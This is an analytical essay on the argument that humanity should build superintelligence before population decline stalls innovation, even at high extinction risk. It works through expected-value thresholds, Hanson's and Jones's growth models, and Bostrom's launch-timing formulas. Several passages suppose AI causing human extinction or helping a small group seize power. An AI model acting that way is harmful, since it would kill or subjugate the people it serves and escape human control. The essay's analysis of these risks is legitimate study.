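# Stagnation or a single bet on superhuman AI: the argument and the case against it

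## The argument and what it assumes

Some writers on technology and the long-run future believe that humanity has about one generation to build artificial intelligence that surpasses people, and that if it fails, progress will stop for a very long time. Combined with the claim that success would bring enormous rewards, this belief yields an argument for building such AI even at a large risk of human extinction. The argument draws on demography, growth economics and decision theory, and on an older worry that a technological civilisation gets only one attempt.

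The argument is that new ideas come from people, and the number of people will soon start to fall. Machines that could do the work of scientists and engineers might take their place, but somebody has to build them while there are still enough scientists and engineers to do it. If nobody does, living standards will stop rising, perhaps for centuries. Building them could rid people of most disease and poverty, or it could kill everyone. The conclusion is that this gamble, which would ordinarily be mad, is worth taking because there is so much to win and so little to look forward to otherwise.

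*AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI) means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, cheaply enough to replace them. The cost matters because a machine as good as an engineer but ten times as expensive would not make up for a shortage of engineers. *Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than people in practically every field. *Stagnation* is a long period in which innovation, and so growth in living standards, is close to zero. *Catastrophe* means human extinction, or an equally permanent loss, caused by AI. *Launch* is the single moment at which someone puts superintelligence to use and exposes everyone to the risk of catastrophe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) concedes that there may never be such a moment, since AI could enter the economy by small steps, but he keeps the simplification because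 it makes the trade-offs easier to see.

With those terms the argument has five premises:

1. Without AGI, innovation stops.
2. The time in which people can build AGI is about a generation.
3. A stagnant world is a great loss.
4. Success is worth so much that a large risk of catastrophe is acceptable.
5. There is no third course, and waiting does not help.

The conclusion is that humanity should build superhuman AI within the generation and accept the risk.

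The listed premises shift from AGI to superintelligence. AGI would be enough to keep innovation going, because that only requires replacing the missing human workers, but the great rewards and most of the danger come from superintelligence. Anyone who uses the whole argument must therefore assume that AGI leads to superintelligence. A reader who thinks society could build AGI and stop there rejects the last premise, because stopping at AGI would be a third option.

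### The acceptable-risk threshold

People usually judge whether a risk is large by its *expected value*, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning £50, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of £5.

Let S be the value of a successful launch, C the value of a catastrophe and Q the value of the status quo, meaning the future without superintelligence. If the probability of catastrophe is p, launching has an expected value of (1 − p)S + pC, and not launching has the value Q. Launching is better when

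(1 − p)S + pC > Q.

The left side is the same as S − p(S − C). Solving for p gives the *acceptable-risk threshold*, written p*, the highest probability of catastrophe at which launching still has the better expected outcome:

**p\* = (S − Q) / (S − C)**

or, in words, success minus status quo, divided by success minus catastrophe.

Suppose a catastrophe is worth 0, the status quo 100 and success 150. The threshold p* is then 50/150, or 33%. At that risk, a launch has a two-thirds chance of 150, so its expected value is 100, the same as the status quo. If stagnation lowers the value of the status quo to 80, the threshold rises to 70/150, or 47%, even though nothing about the AI has changed.

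The threshold depends only on where the status quo falls between catastrophe and success, so doubling all three values, or adding a thousand to each, does not change it. With catastrophe at 0, the status quo at 100 and success at 150, the status quo is two-thirds of the way up, and the threshold is the remaining third. Most disagreements about acceptable risk are fundamentally about where to place the status quo on this scale.

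In this example, stagnation changes whether someone should favour a launch only if they put the risk of catastrophe between 33% and 47%. Someone who puts it at 20% values a launch at 120 and should favour it with or without stagnation, while someone who puts it at 60% values a launch at 60 and should refuse in both cases. Stagnation can affect the decision even if it is not certain. If its chance is one half, the status quo is worth 90 on average, and the threshold for refusing a launch is a 40% risk of catastrophe.

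### Why the conclusion needs all five premises

If innovation continues without AGI, the value of the status quo returns to 100 and the case for the gamble weakens, with a threshold of 33%. The same happens if innovation stops but people still live good lives without novelty, because stagnation then barely lowers the value of the status quo. A bleak status quo also doesn't justify much risk unless the rewards of success are great. If success is worth 110 instead of 150, and stagnation still lowers the status quo to 80, the threshold drops to 27%.

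The deadline, which does not appear in the formula, is included to rule out building the AI later, when people understand it better. If the opportunity lasted two centuries, a threshold of 47% would be no reason to hurry.

The argument depends heavily on its last assumption, that there is no third course, because the threshold only compares launching now with never launching. Suppose the risk today is 30%. Launching is then worth 105, which beats both a stagnant world at 80 and a healthy one at 100. But suppose ten years of research would cut the risk to 10%, while the delay would lower the value of success from 150 to 145. Waiting is then worth nine-tenths of 145, or about 130, so launching today would be a mistake even though it passes the test. A high threshold therefore can't justify launching now unless someone has also shown that waiting is impossible or useless.

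The formula also simplifies by allowing only two results of a launch. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, rejects a common "all or nothing" view of this kind. In that view, either people fail to align AI, that is, to make it pursue what they intend, and humanity permanently loses control, or they succeed and the AI solves everything else. But an AI that does just what its owners want could still help a small group seize power, for instance, or speed up the invention of new weapons. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, "success" is an average over good and bad futures. Suppose one aligned future in five is a dictatorship worth only 50. Success is then worth 130 on average instead of 150, and with the status quo at 100 the threshold falls from 33% to 23%.

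### Whose interests count

The numbers also depend on whose lives are counted. On a *person-affecting view*, only the interests of people who exist now or will exist regardless of what we choose count. On an *impersonal view*, the lives of possible future people count too, so extinction is bad both because it kills people and because it prevents later generations from existing. Bostrom observes that the first view emphasizes individual mortality and the second emphasizes the survival of the species.

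The effect on the threshold can be drastic. In the first example, the values for people alive today were 0 for catastrophe, 100 for the status quo and 150 for success. If future generations would add another 900 as long as humanity survives, with or without superintelligence, the status quo is worth 1,000 and success 1,050, while catastrophe stays at 0. The threshold falls from 33% to about 5%, because humanity would get nearly all of that value without the bet.

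The impersonal view does not always favour caution. If superintelligence would make the future so much larger or better that success is worth 2,000, the threshold rises back to 50%. And if stagnation ended in the collapse of civilisation, the status quo would also lose most of those 900 points. The person-affecting view is simpler to apply because it doesn't require guessing how many people will ever live, but that is hardly a reason to think it is true.

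### From Hoyle's "one-shot affair" to the present argument

The idea that civilisation has a single chance is older than any serious prospect of AGI. In *Of Men and Galaxies*, the astronomer Fred Hoyle (1964) argued against the consoling idea that another species will take over if humans fail on Earth. He reasoned that people had used up, or soon would, the coal, the oil and the high-grade ores, and that without them no species could climb from primitive conditions to advanced technology. He called this a "one-shot affair", and thought that every other planetary system would likewise get "one chance, and one chance only".

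Hoyle's remark supports caution as much as boldness, because having no second attempt is a reason both to keep progress going and to avoid risking extinction. He also thought that one chance per planet still allowed for a great many successes. In *Books*, a review for Caltech's magazine, the mathematician Joel Franklin traced the book to three lectures at the University of Washington and quoted Hoyle's guess that "a million or more" civilisations might be in touch with one another across the galaxy.

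The link to AI came almost at once. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He meant a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, which is close to what people now call superintelligence. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book on AI risk, James Barrat interprets Good as worrying that humanity faced many problems, including war and the nuclear arms race, that only better thinking could solve. On that reading, Good's argument is distinct from the stagnation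 argument, but both present a machine as the way out of a bleak status quo.

Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention anyone need make only if it were "docile enough" to explain how to keep it under control. People often leave out this condition when they quote him, and he gave no probability that it would be met. His longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

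The investor Peter Thiel brought the idea of stagnation into the argument. In *The Challenge of the Future*, an extract from his book *Zero to One* printed in *Fortune*, Thiel (2014) recalled that people in the late 1960s looked forward to a four-day week and holidays on the moon. Smartphones arrived instead, and he wrote that only computers and communications had improved dramatically since the middle of the century. He thought the earlier generation had been wrong to expect a better future "as something automatic". His complaint relies on a distinction, explained in a chapter-by-chapter *Book Summary*, between two kinds of progress: spreading what already works around the world and doing something new. The first can continue while the second slows, so stagnation in this sense is easy to overlook while poor countries are still catching up.

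The closing chapter of *Zero to One* is titled "Stagnation or Singularity?" The singularity is the point at which technology, in most versions AI that improves itself, transforms the world faster than people can follow. According to Shortform's *Technology and the Future*, a summary of the book's discussion, Thiel takes four possible futures from Bostrom: civilisation may rise and collapse in cycles, level off once poor countries have caught up with rich ones, go extinct, or take off into something far better. The chapter title offers only two, and much of the later dispute is about whether anyone has justified narrowing four futures to two. Thiel returned to the subject in a 2025 *New York Times* interview, which provoked a rejoinder, *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation* (2025).

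The deadline comes largely from the economist Robin Hanson, who argued in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a blog post from about 2023, that falling fertility will halt innovation after at most the equivalent of another century of progress at past rates, unless cheap human-level AI arrives first. Unlike Hoyle, he expects innovation to start again once fertility has recovered, "plausibly many centuries later". Anyone who weighs this outcome against extinction should count it as a very long pause rather than a final failure.

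Hanson and Thiel make the case that progress is in danger, that time is short and that the loss would be great. In his post, Hanson neither estimates the chance that AI kills everyone nor calculates how high a chance would be tolerable. Bostrom does calculate a tolerable chance, without assuming stagnation. He compares about 40 remaining years of life with some 1,400 if superintelligence defeats ageing. With catastrophe valued at 0, the threshold formula then gives 97%. If stagnation cut the 40 years to 32, the same one-fifth loss as in the worked example, the threshold would move by less than one percentage point. With so many years to gain, it hardly matters whether innovation stops. But Bostrom does not hold the fifth premise. After working out the choice between now and never, he sets that choice aside and spends most of the paper on how long to wait.

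## The case that innovation ends without human-level AI

The premise that innovation stops without AGI depends mostly on a forecast about population. Hanson argues for the premise in several blog posts, and the Stanford economist Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion with a growth model. Thiel separately claims that progress outside computing slowed about fifty years ago, when world population was still growing fast.

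### Hanson's argument from falling fertility

Hanson's argument has four steps:

1. The rate at which people find innovations is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy.
2. Fertility is falling, so world population will peak in about thirty years and then decline.
3. With fewer people, the world economy will shrink.
4. Innovation will shrink with the economy and "grind to a halt".

Hanson defends the link between innovation and the size of the economy in an earlier post, *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*. People try the easiest and most rewarding ideas first, so the remaining ones are harder, but a richer world with better tools also finds ideas more easily. Growth would have slowed over time if the first effect were stronger, or sped up if the second were. Apart from a few rare jumps, growth has been roughly exponential, so he concludes that the two effects about cancel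 out. He also doubts that policy can break the link, since firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation without much success.

A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to hold steady. Rich countries average about 1.4, and some have fallen to 0.8, according to a passage by Hanson that an economics blog reprinted in *Declining fertility rates* (2023). Population keeps growing for another 15 to 30 years after fertility drops below replacement, the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde told Derek Thompson in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*. A country with many young adults can have more births than deaths even if each couple has few children.

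At 1.4 children per woman, humanity would take about 1,660 years to die out, but Hanson does not expect that to happen. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he predicts that insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews, will eventually reverse the decline. He says they would probably discard many values and innovations that people now hold dear, so a world that started innovating again might be very different from today's.

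A reader of the earlier post objected to the word "halt", because an economy half the size should still innovate, only more slowly. Hanson later explained that he takes total innovation so far to be proportional to all the economic activity there has ever been, and measures progress by the percentage each new period adds to that total. In an economy that doubles every 24 years, each year adds about 2.9%. If the economy then peaks and halves every 60 years, a year's activity adds only 1.2% thirty years after the peak and 0.6% after sixty years. By then the economy is half its peak size, but progress has slowed by almost four-fifths, because each year adds less to a larger total.

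On the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson said that innovation would stop "soon after" the world economy began to decline. His own assumptions imply a slower end. The slowdown would be obvious within a generation, but innovation would still add about a quarter of one per cent a year 120 years after the peak.

### How much innovation is left

In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson estimates how much innovation people can still expect before the pause. The post almost certainly dates from the second half of 2023, because he equates "73.3 years from now" with roughly 2097, and the economics blog was quoting his posts on fertility by 19 October 2023.

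He simplifies the future to a single switch. The world economy keeps doubling every D years until the peak, and from then on it halves every H years forever. Let Y be its yearly output at the peak. Although the decline never ends, the total output of the shrinking economy is finite, because each halving period contributes half as much as the one before. The total is

Y × H / ln 2,

where ln 2, about 0.69, converts halvings into a continuous rate. If the economy had instead kept doubling, it would have produced over the next T years

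Y × (D / ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1).

Innovation is proportional to output, so equal totals mean equal amounts of innovation. When the two expressions are equal, Y and ln 2 cancel, which leaves D × (2^(T/D) − 1) = H. Dividing by D and adding 1 gives 2^(T/D) = 1 + H/D, and therefore

**T = D log₂(1 + H/D)**

T is the number of years of ordinary growth that would produce as much innovation as the entire decline. If the economy shrinks as fast as it used to grow, so that H equals D, the endless decline produces only as much innovation as one more doubling of the economy would have.

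Hanson sets D at 23.9 years, the average since 1980, and uses population as a stand-in for the economy when he estimates H. With 30-year generations, and counting the 30 years of growth before the peak, he gets these results:

| Children per woman | Halving time (H) | Years' worth of innovation after the peak (T) | Total, with the 30 years before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 years | 28 | 58 |
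| 1.48 | 60 years | 43 | 73 |
| 1.68 | 120 years | 62 | 92 |

The 1.68 in the last row looks like a mistake. If replacement is 2.1, as the other two rows imply, 1.68 children per woman would halve the population in about 93 years and give a total of 85. A halving time of 120 years corresponds to fertility of about 1.77. The error makes little difference. The choice of D also matters little, since using the average doubling time since 1961, 20 years, lowers the middle estimate only from 73 to 70. Hanson thinks all his totals are slightly too high, because in reality growth would slow before the peak. He accepts that the peak might come later than he assumes, but doubts that such refinements would change the answer much.

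One reader replied that innovation should be measured per year of human life lived, not per calendar year. If half as many people make half as many discoveries, that rate stays the same, and someone who didn't know which person in history they would be would have no reason to mind the slower pace. That is a fair point about the average over all of history, but people living through the decline would still see much less improvement in their own lifetimes.

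Hanson's totals range from nearly two generations to about three. The idea that humanity has one generation fits only the thirty years before the peak, and he expects at least nearly as much innovation again afterwards. But this later innovation comes slowly. With a halving time of 60 years, a technology that needs 50 more years of progress at the old rate would arrive in about 62 years. One that needs 70 would take more than two centuries, and one that needs 75 would never arrive unless growth resumed. So there is no deadline for building AGI, but if it is somewhat harder than expected, the delay could be very long.

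Hanson thought that reaching human-level AI in time would be "quite a challenge", and that policies to slow AI down would make it harder still. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he puts the start of the pause about 40 years away and calls human-level AI before then an "off chance". Older notes from AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, give some background to this view. He expects intelligence to come from many tools, none fully general, and to improve through many small advances, as industry has.

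AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, and if Hanson was too pessimistic about its progress, his deadline matters less. If AGI is possible within fifteen years, population would still be growing when it arrived, and builders could spend another decade on safety without running short of engineers. If Hanson was right that AGI is very hard, the deadline matters, but even a determined effort would probably miss it. His argument is a strong reason to hurry now only if AGI is far enough away for population decline to interfere, but close enough for hurrying to help.

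### Jones's Empty Planet model

Mainstream growth economics supports the link from population to innovation. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (*American Economic Review*, 2022), Charles Jones worked out what standard models imply if population shrinks. Economists had nearly always assumed that it would grow or hold steady. Hanson cites Jones's model to support his argument.

The model starts from the fact that everyone can use the same idea, such as the design of a vaccine, whereas only one person can burn a given barrel of oil. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, however many people share it. Since ideas come from people, a larger population adds to the stock faster.

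In the older models, which Paul Romer and others developed around 1990, the growth rate of knowledge is simply proportional to the number of people. A constant population then gives constant growth forever. But if population falls by a fraction η each year, the growth rate falls at the same pace, and all future growth adds up to a finite amount. If g is the growth rate at the start, income per person levels off at

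**e^(g/η) times today's income.**

With initial growth of 2% a year and a population decline of 1% a year, that is e², or 7.4 times. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result, in which living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes.

The newer models, which economists call semi-endogenous, add that ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. A number β measures how much harder. Jones takes his estimate from Bloom and colleagues (2020), who found a β of about 3 across a range of case studies. This means that when knowledge doubles, the same number of people achieve only one-eighth of the previous percentage growth. In the simplest case, income per person levels off at

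**(1 + βg/η)^(1/β) times today's income.**

With the same growth and the same decline as before, that is the cube root of 7, or 1.9 times.

The two versions differ only in how much people get out of the same effort. A population that shrinks by 1% a year will do as much work on new ideas, over all future years, as today's population would do in 100 years. In the older version, each of those 100 years of effort raises income by 2%, however much people already know. In the newer one, each discovery makes the next harder, so the gain from a year of effort falls from nearly 2% to very little. Income therefore ends at 1.9 in the newer version, equivalent to 32 years of steady 2% growth, and at 7.4 in the older one, equivalent to 100 years. For the same rate of decline, Hanson's formula gives about 47 years' worth of growth after the peak, though he measures the whole economy and Jones measures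 income per person.

*The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2021), the slides for a talk at the Hoover Institution, used the 2% starting rate. In the published paper, which starts from 1%, income ends at 2.7 times today's level in the older version and about 1.6 to 1.9 times in the newer one. The range in the newer version comes from two readings of the estimates by Bloom and colleagues. With 2% growth, the more favourable reading would give about 2.5 instead of 1.9.

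In the newer version, much of the slowdown would happen even without a falling population. If population stayed constant, growth would still drop from 2% to 0.5% within fifty years because ideas would be harder to find. If population fell by 1% a year, growth would drop to about 0.36%. The shrinking population would also cap income, which would never quite reach 1.9 times today's level. With a constant population, income would reach that level after a century and keep rising, though ever more slowly. The strict claim that innovation ends therefore depends on population continuing to fall, and that forecast is open to dispute. Gilson (2022) reports in *Baby Bust* that the United Nations expected population to stabilise by the early twenty-second century.

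A related calculation suggests that growth could slow sharply even without a population decline. *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's summary of Jones's accounting of American growth since the 1950s. Incomes rose 2% a year, and about 1.7 points of that came from changes that cannot go on forever, such as a rising level of education.

Jones considers two ways a shrinking population might keep getting richer. First, fewer people would share the buildings and machines left by earlier generations, but these wear out at 3 to 5% a year or more, while population would fall by perhaps 1%, so the advantage would not last. Second, better schooling could make each person more inventive, but every generation has to start learning from scratch, and Jones sees no evidence that the same sixteen years of education can produce ever more capable people.

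He also finds a deadline for raising the birth rate. Parents in his model have children because they want them, and ignore the ideas those children may contribute, so they have fewer than would be best for everyone. A policy that took those ideas into account would encourage larger families. But as knowledge accumulates and population shrinks, one more person's ideas add proportionately less to what people already know, and this reason for encouraging births weakens. If society waits too long, even the best policy in the model ends in permanent decline.

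The stagnation in this model is fairly comfortable, since income stops rising but never falls. Sam Kortum (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, a set of slides discussing Jones's paper, imagined the last million people on earth and wrote that he was "not sure I care if they’re only 2.7 times richer than us". Hanson is more pessimistic. He expects a shrinking economy to lose the savings from large-scale production, and people to keep patching old systems that a growing economy would have replaced. The workforce would also be older, with more retired people to support. He acknowledges some gains, including less congestion and less environmental damage. Jones's numbers alone are good evidence that growth would end, but they give little reason to call the result a disaster.

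Jones says his model studies one force and is "not a prediction". One of the other possibilities he lists is that AI might produce ideas so that people are no longer necessary. In *What if we could automate invention?*, Matt Clancy weighs the same prospect against the worry that progress is getting harder while population growth slows. AGI would be enough to escape the Empty Planet, because the number of people matters in the model only for finding ideas. But the model doesn't show that AGI is necessary. Tools that made each person 1% more productive at finding ideas every year would cancel out a 1% annual population decline, and the economy would behave as if population were constant.

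### Thiel's claim that progress has already slowed

Thiel's view of stagnation does not depend on low birth rates. *The Nation* (2025) summarised it as the worry that Western civilisation entered a long stagnation in the 1970s, which will continue unless there is a radical shake-up. In an interview with Ross Douthat published in the *New York Times* on 26 June 2025, Thiel said that without AI there is "just nothing going on".

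Economic statistics give him some support. Freethink's *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*, a chapter from a book on progress, accepts that growth has slowed since about 1970, both in total output and in total factor productivity (the part of output that extra labour and capital do not explain). Hanson's figures also show a slowdown. If the world economy has doubled every 20 years on average since 1961 but only every 24 years since 1980, it must have doubled about every 15 years between 1961 and 1980. Slower population growth accounts for some of that difference.

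The rejoinder *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* argues that Thiel has a narrow and romantic idea of progress. It adds that small improvements and new combinations of existing technologies often add up to a transformation, and that the internet and AI are far from trivial. This is a good reason not to judge progress by the absence of flying cars, but it doesn't explain why productivity grew more slowly. The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, in an interview for Chicago Booth's *Ship in a bottle*, calls the personal computer and the web "astoundingly powerful technologies" and is puzzled that they brought only about a decade of faster productivity growth, mostly in the United States.

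Thiel's claim is also awkward for Hanson. The world economy is several times larger than it was in 1970, so if innovation were proportional to its size, people should be finding several times as many innovations each year. Thiel sees fewer outside computing. Both observations can fit the semi-endogenous models, in which research has to keep expanding just to sustain the same rate of growth. The economist Robert Gordon has a related explanation, that the great inventions of 1870 to 1970, such as electricity and the car, "could only happen once". The Freethink chapter discusses this explanation and objects that the same is true of every invention.

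Thiel puts more of the blame on institutions. He told The Harvard Salient in *Interview with Peter Thiel* that a lack of money cannot be the main problem in science, because "the inputs have gone up a lot". He points instead to the bureaucratisation of science during the Second World War. As he understands the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos, the government used public money to enormously expand an existing free market of scientists, but created a monoculture in the process.

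Whether AGI is the only way to end the slowdown depends on its cause. If ideas are harder to find, the world needs many more minds looking for them, and machines are an obvious source. If scientific institutions are the cause, reforming them might revive progress without AGI, and AGI might disappoint without reform. Frey sees a real risk that AI will fall short of expectations, partly because institutions may fail to adjust.

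Thiel nevertheless believes that AI is the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation, according to *EA as Antichrist*, a post that sets out his views without endorsing them. But in the *New York Times* interview he said that he expects it to fall short of transforming society. His views therefore support the claim that the world needs AI in order to keep progressing, but not the claim that success would be worth a large risk of extinction, which requires far greater gains than he expects.

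## The case that people alive today should accept a high risk

Superintelligence could bring gains on that scale if it cured ageing. Bostrom rests his case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* largely on this possibility. Everyone alive today will otherwise die, most of them within a few decades, so he thinks even a high probability of catastrophe can be worth accepting for a chance at a far longer life. In his view, the status quo is bleak because of ordinary death, not stagnation. In his models, a catastrophe kills everyone at launch.

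### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Opponents of superintelligence sometimes compare building it to playing Russian roulette, and ask how anyone could expose the whole species to even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation. But a person who plays Russian roulette is usually healthy and gains nothing by surviving. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes.

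Bostrom prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing chance of dying on any given day. Bypass surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but success would bring many more years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on four factors, each represented by a number in his models: how the patient feels about risk, how much they care about the distant future, how much better they would feel afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon might soon be available.

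The comparison is limited because a patient chooses for themselves, and a failed operation doesn't prevent later generations from existing. Many of the objections to Bostrom therefore concern consent and future people. He deliberately leaves future people out and adopts the person-affecting view. In a discussion under the online version of the paper, he wrote that he would not argue that this view is correct, but that it may be part of a more plausible one. People therefore have reason to act on his results only to the extent that they care about those now alive.

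### The choice between now and never

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. He supposes that after a successful launch, medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07%. Someone who faced that same risk every year would live another 1,400 years on average.

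With catastrophe valued at 0, the threshold is 1 − 40/1,400, or the 97% already mentioned. At a risk of exactly 97%, people would trade 40 fairly secure years for a 3% chance of 1,400, which averages 42. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The general version uses yearly death rates. If a person's chance of dying is the same every year, their life expectancy is 1 divided by that chance, so a rate of 1/40 gives 40 years. Let m₀ be the death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case. With p again the probability of catastrophe, launching gives more quality-adjusted years when (1 − p) × q₁/m₁ is greater than q₀/m₀, which means that

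**p < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)**

| Life expectancy after success | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Commenters complained that the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary. Bostrom agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary, but said he wanted only to show that life expectancy rises even at high levels of risk, because he had seen opponents of AI claim the opposite. The exact figure matters little, because even if only one successful launch in ten cured ageing and the other nine changed nothing, success would give people 176 years on average and the threshold would still be 77%.

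The assumption that nothing is worse than death matters more. One commenter argued that a launch might leave large numbers of people in inescapable servitude, perhaps because powerful people had aligned the AI to themselves. If this were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, and were the only way a launch could fail, the threshold would fall to 49%. That is an extreme case, but the model leaves out all outcomes worse than death, and including any of them would lower the threshold.

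### How long to wait

Bostrom then asks when to launch if waiting makes the launch safer. Suppose that research lowers the risk by the same percentage every year, starting from p₀. If the risk falls by 10% a year, a launch that is 50% risky now will be 45% risky next year and 40.5% risky the year after. As a continuous rate, written r, that is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. After t years the risk is p₀e^(−rt), and life expectancy is

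E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

Everything before the plus sign is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The rest is the chance of living until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1/m₁ years that follow.

The best moment to launch is when a little more waiting would cost as much as it gained. If the risk has fallen to p, another year of research lowers it by about rp, and each bit of that reduction is worth 1/m₁ years. People also live through the year itself. But a share m₀ of them die during it, and each of those loses a (1 − p) chance of 1/m₁ years. The gains and losses balance when

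rp/m₁ + 1 = m₀(1 − p)/m₁.

Multiplying by m₁ and collecting the terms in p gives the risk at the best moment to launch:

**p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)**

The starting risk p₀ does not appear. It affects only how long the risk takes to come down to this level, and setting p₀e^(−rt) equal to it gives the best delay:

**t\* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]**

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the risk is already low enough and waiting only costs lives.

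With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and r = 0.105, it is best to launch once the risk is about 19% or lower. At 19%, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them, or 2% of everyone, would have survived an immediate launch. If the initial risk is 10%, there is no reason to wait. The wait is about eight months from an initial risk of 20%, 9.4 years from 50%, and only about 16 years from 99%.

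In the 50% case, launching at once gives a life expectancy of 700 years, and waiting 9.4 years raises it to about 910. About 21% of the people alive at the start die of ordinary causes before the launch. The rest then face a 19% chance of dying in a catastrophe, so each person's chance of reaching the long life rises from 50% to about 64%.

In the waiting model, the best launch risk equals the simple model's now-or-never threshold, 1 − m₁/m₀, multiplied by m₀/(m₀ + r), where r is the yearly rate at which safety research lowers the risk. If research achieves nothing, r is zero and the best launch risk is the full threshold of 97%. If research lowers the risk by 10% a year, the best launch risk falls to about a fifth of that. It falls because people can wait for a safer launch, even though the benefit of success is unchanged.

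| Yearly fall in risk | Highest risk at which to launch at once | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

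The 31.4 corrects a misprint. Bostrom has 14.3 years there, but a commenter who rebuilt the model noticed that his formula gives 31.4.

Waiting a long time makes sense only when the risk is high and safety research reduces it slowly, because fast research would make a long wait unnecessary and useless research would make any wait pointless. In more detailed models, where safety research speeds up once there is a finished system to study and test, Bostrom usually finds that a pause of months or a few years at that stage is best.

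In the model, the best time to launch is when the risk falls to a certain level, so the date depends on how quickly research gets there. If the best wait is three years now, it will be two years when people repeat the calculation next year, because they will start from a lower risk. This resolves a puzzle the same commenter raised: if the best wait for whoever is alive were always three years, nobody would ever launch.

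It also supports haste less strongly than its short delays suggest, because launching later than the best moment often reduces life expectancy only slightly. The commenter calculated that with an initial risk of 20% and research that lowers it by 10% a year, the best time to launch is after eight months, which gives people about 1,120 years of life on average. Waiting 11 years reduces that by a tenth, to 1,008, but cuts the risk of catastrophe from 19% to about 6%. Someone who cared even moderately about future generations might well accept that loss.

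### Where stagnation enters the model

Stagnation hardly affects the choice between launching now and never launching, but it can affect how long people should wait. Suppose that ordinary medical progress would give the average person 100 more years instead of 40. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching would fall only from 97% to 93%. But fewer people would die during the wait, so the risk at which it is best to launch would fall from 19% to 8%, and the best delay if the risk starts at 50% would rise from 9.4 years to about 17.

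Bostrom recognises the effect. He writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years without AGI, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, when the risk would be minimal. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is several decades away. A commenter objected that he models the pace of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely the breakthrough is. That is a serious gap, because his case for short delays depends on people continuing to die at today's rate until the launch.

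Someone who accepts the stagnation argument could fill the gap by saying that innovation will end before anyone cures ageing by other means. But Hanson's forecast still leaves medicine nearly two generations' worth of progress, or more, and many young people today would live to benefit.

### Impatience and the quality of life

Bostrom next supposes that people value a year of life less simply because it is further in the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 40 years of the status quo are worth about 18 years lived now, and 1,400 years are worth about 33. The now-or-never threshold then drops from 97% to 44%. Bostrom doesn't give the 44% figure, but it follows from his formulas and agrees with his table for a 3% rate. If safety research achieves nothing, he recommends launching at a risk of 20% and never launching at 50%.

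Discounting also makes waiting more attractive. If research lowers the risk by 10% a year, the best delay rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years when the initial risk is 50%, and from eight months to 2.6 years when it is 20%. If research lowers the risk by only 1% a year, someone facing an initial risk of 50% should wait 29 years instead of launching at once. This is because discounting removes most of the value of the later centuries but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon.

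Better lives after the launch would justify a higher risk and a shorter delay. If each year is twice as good as a year now, the 44% threshold rises to 72%, and the best delay when the risk starts at 50% falls from 11.3 to 6.7 years. If each year is ten times as good, the best delay is 4.1 years. But with a discount rate of 3% and research that lowers the risk by 10% a year, an immediate launch at a risk above 34% can't be justified, however good life would be afterward. At a 50% risk, even someone who expected paradise should wait about three and a half years, because paradise would probably still be available and they would be more likely to reach it.

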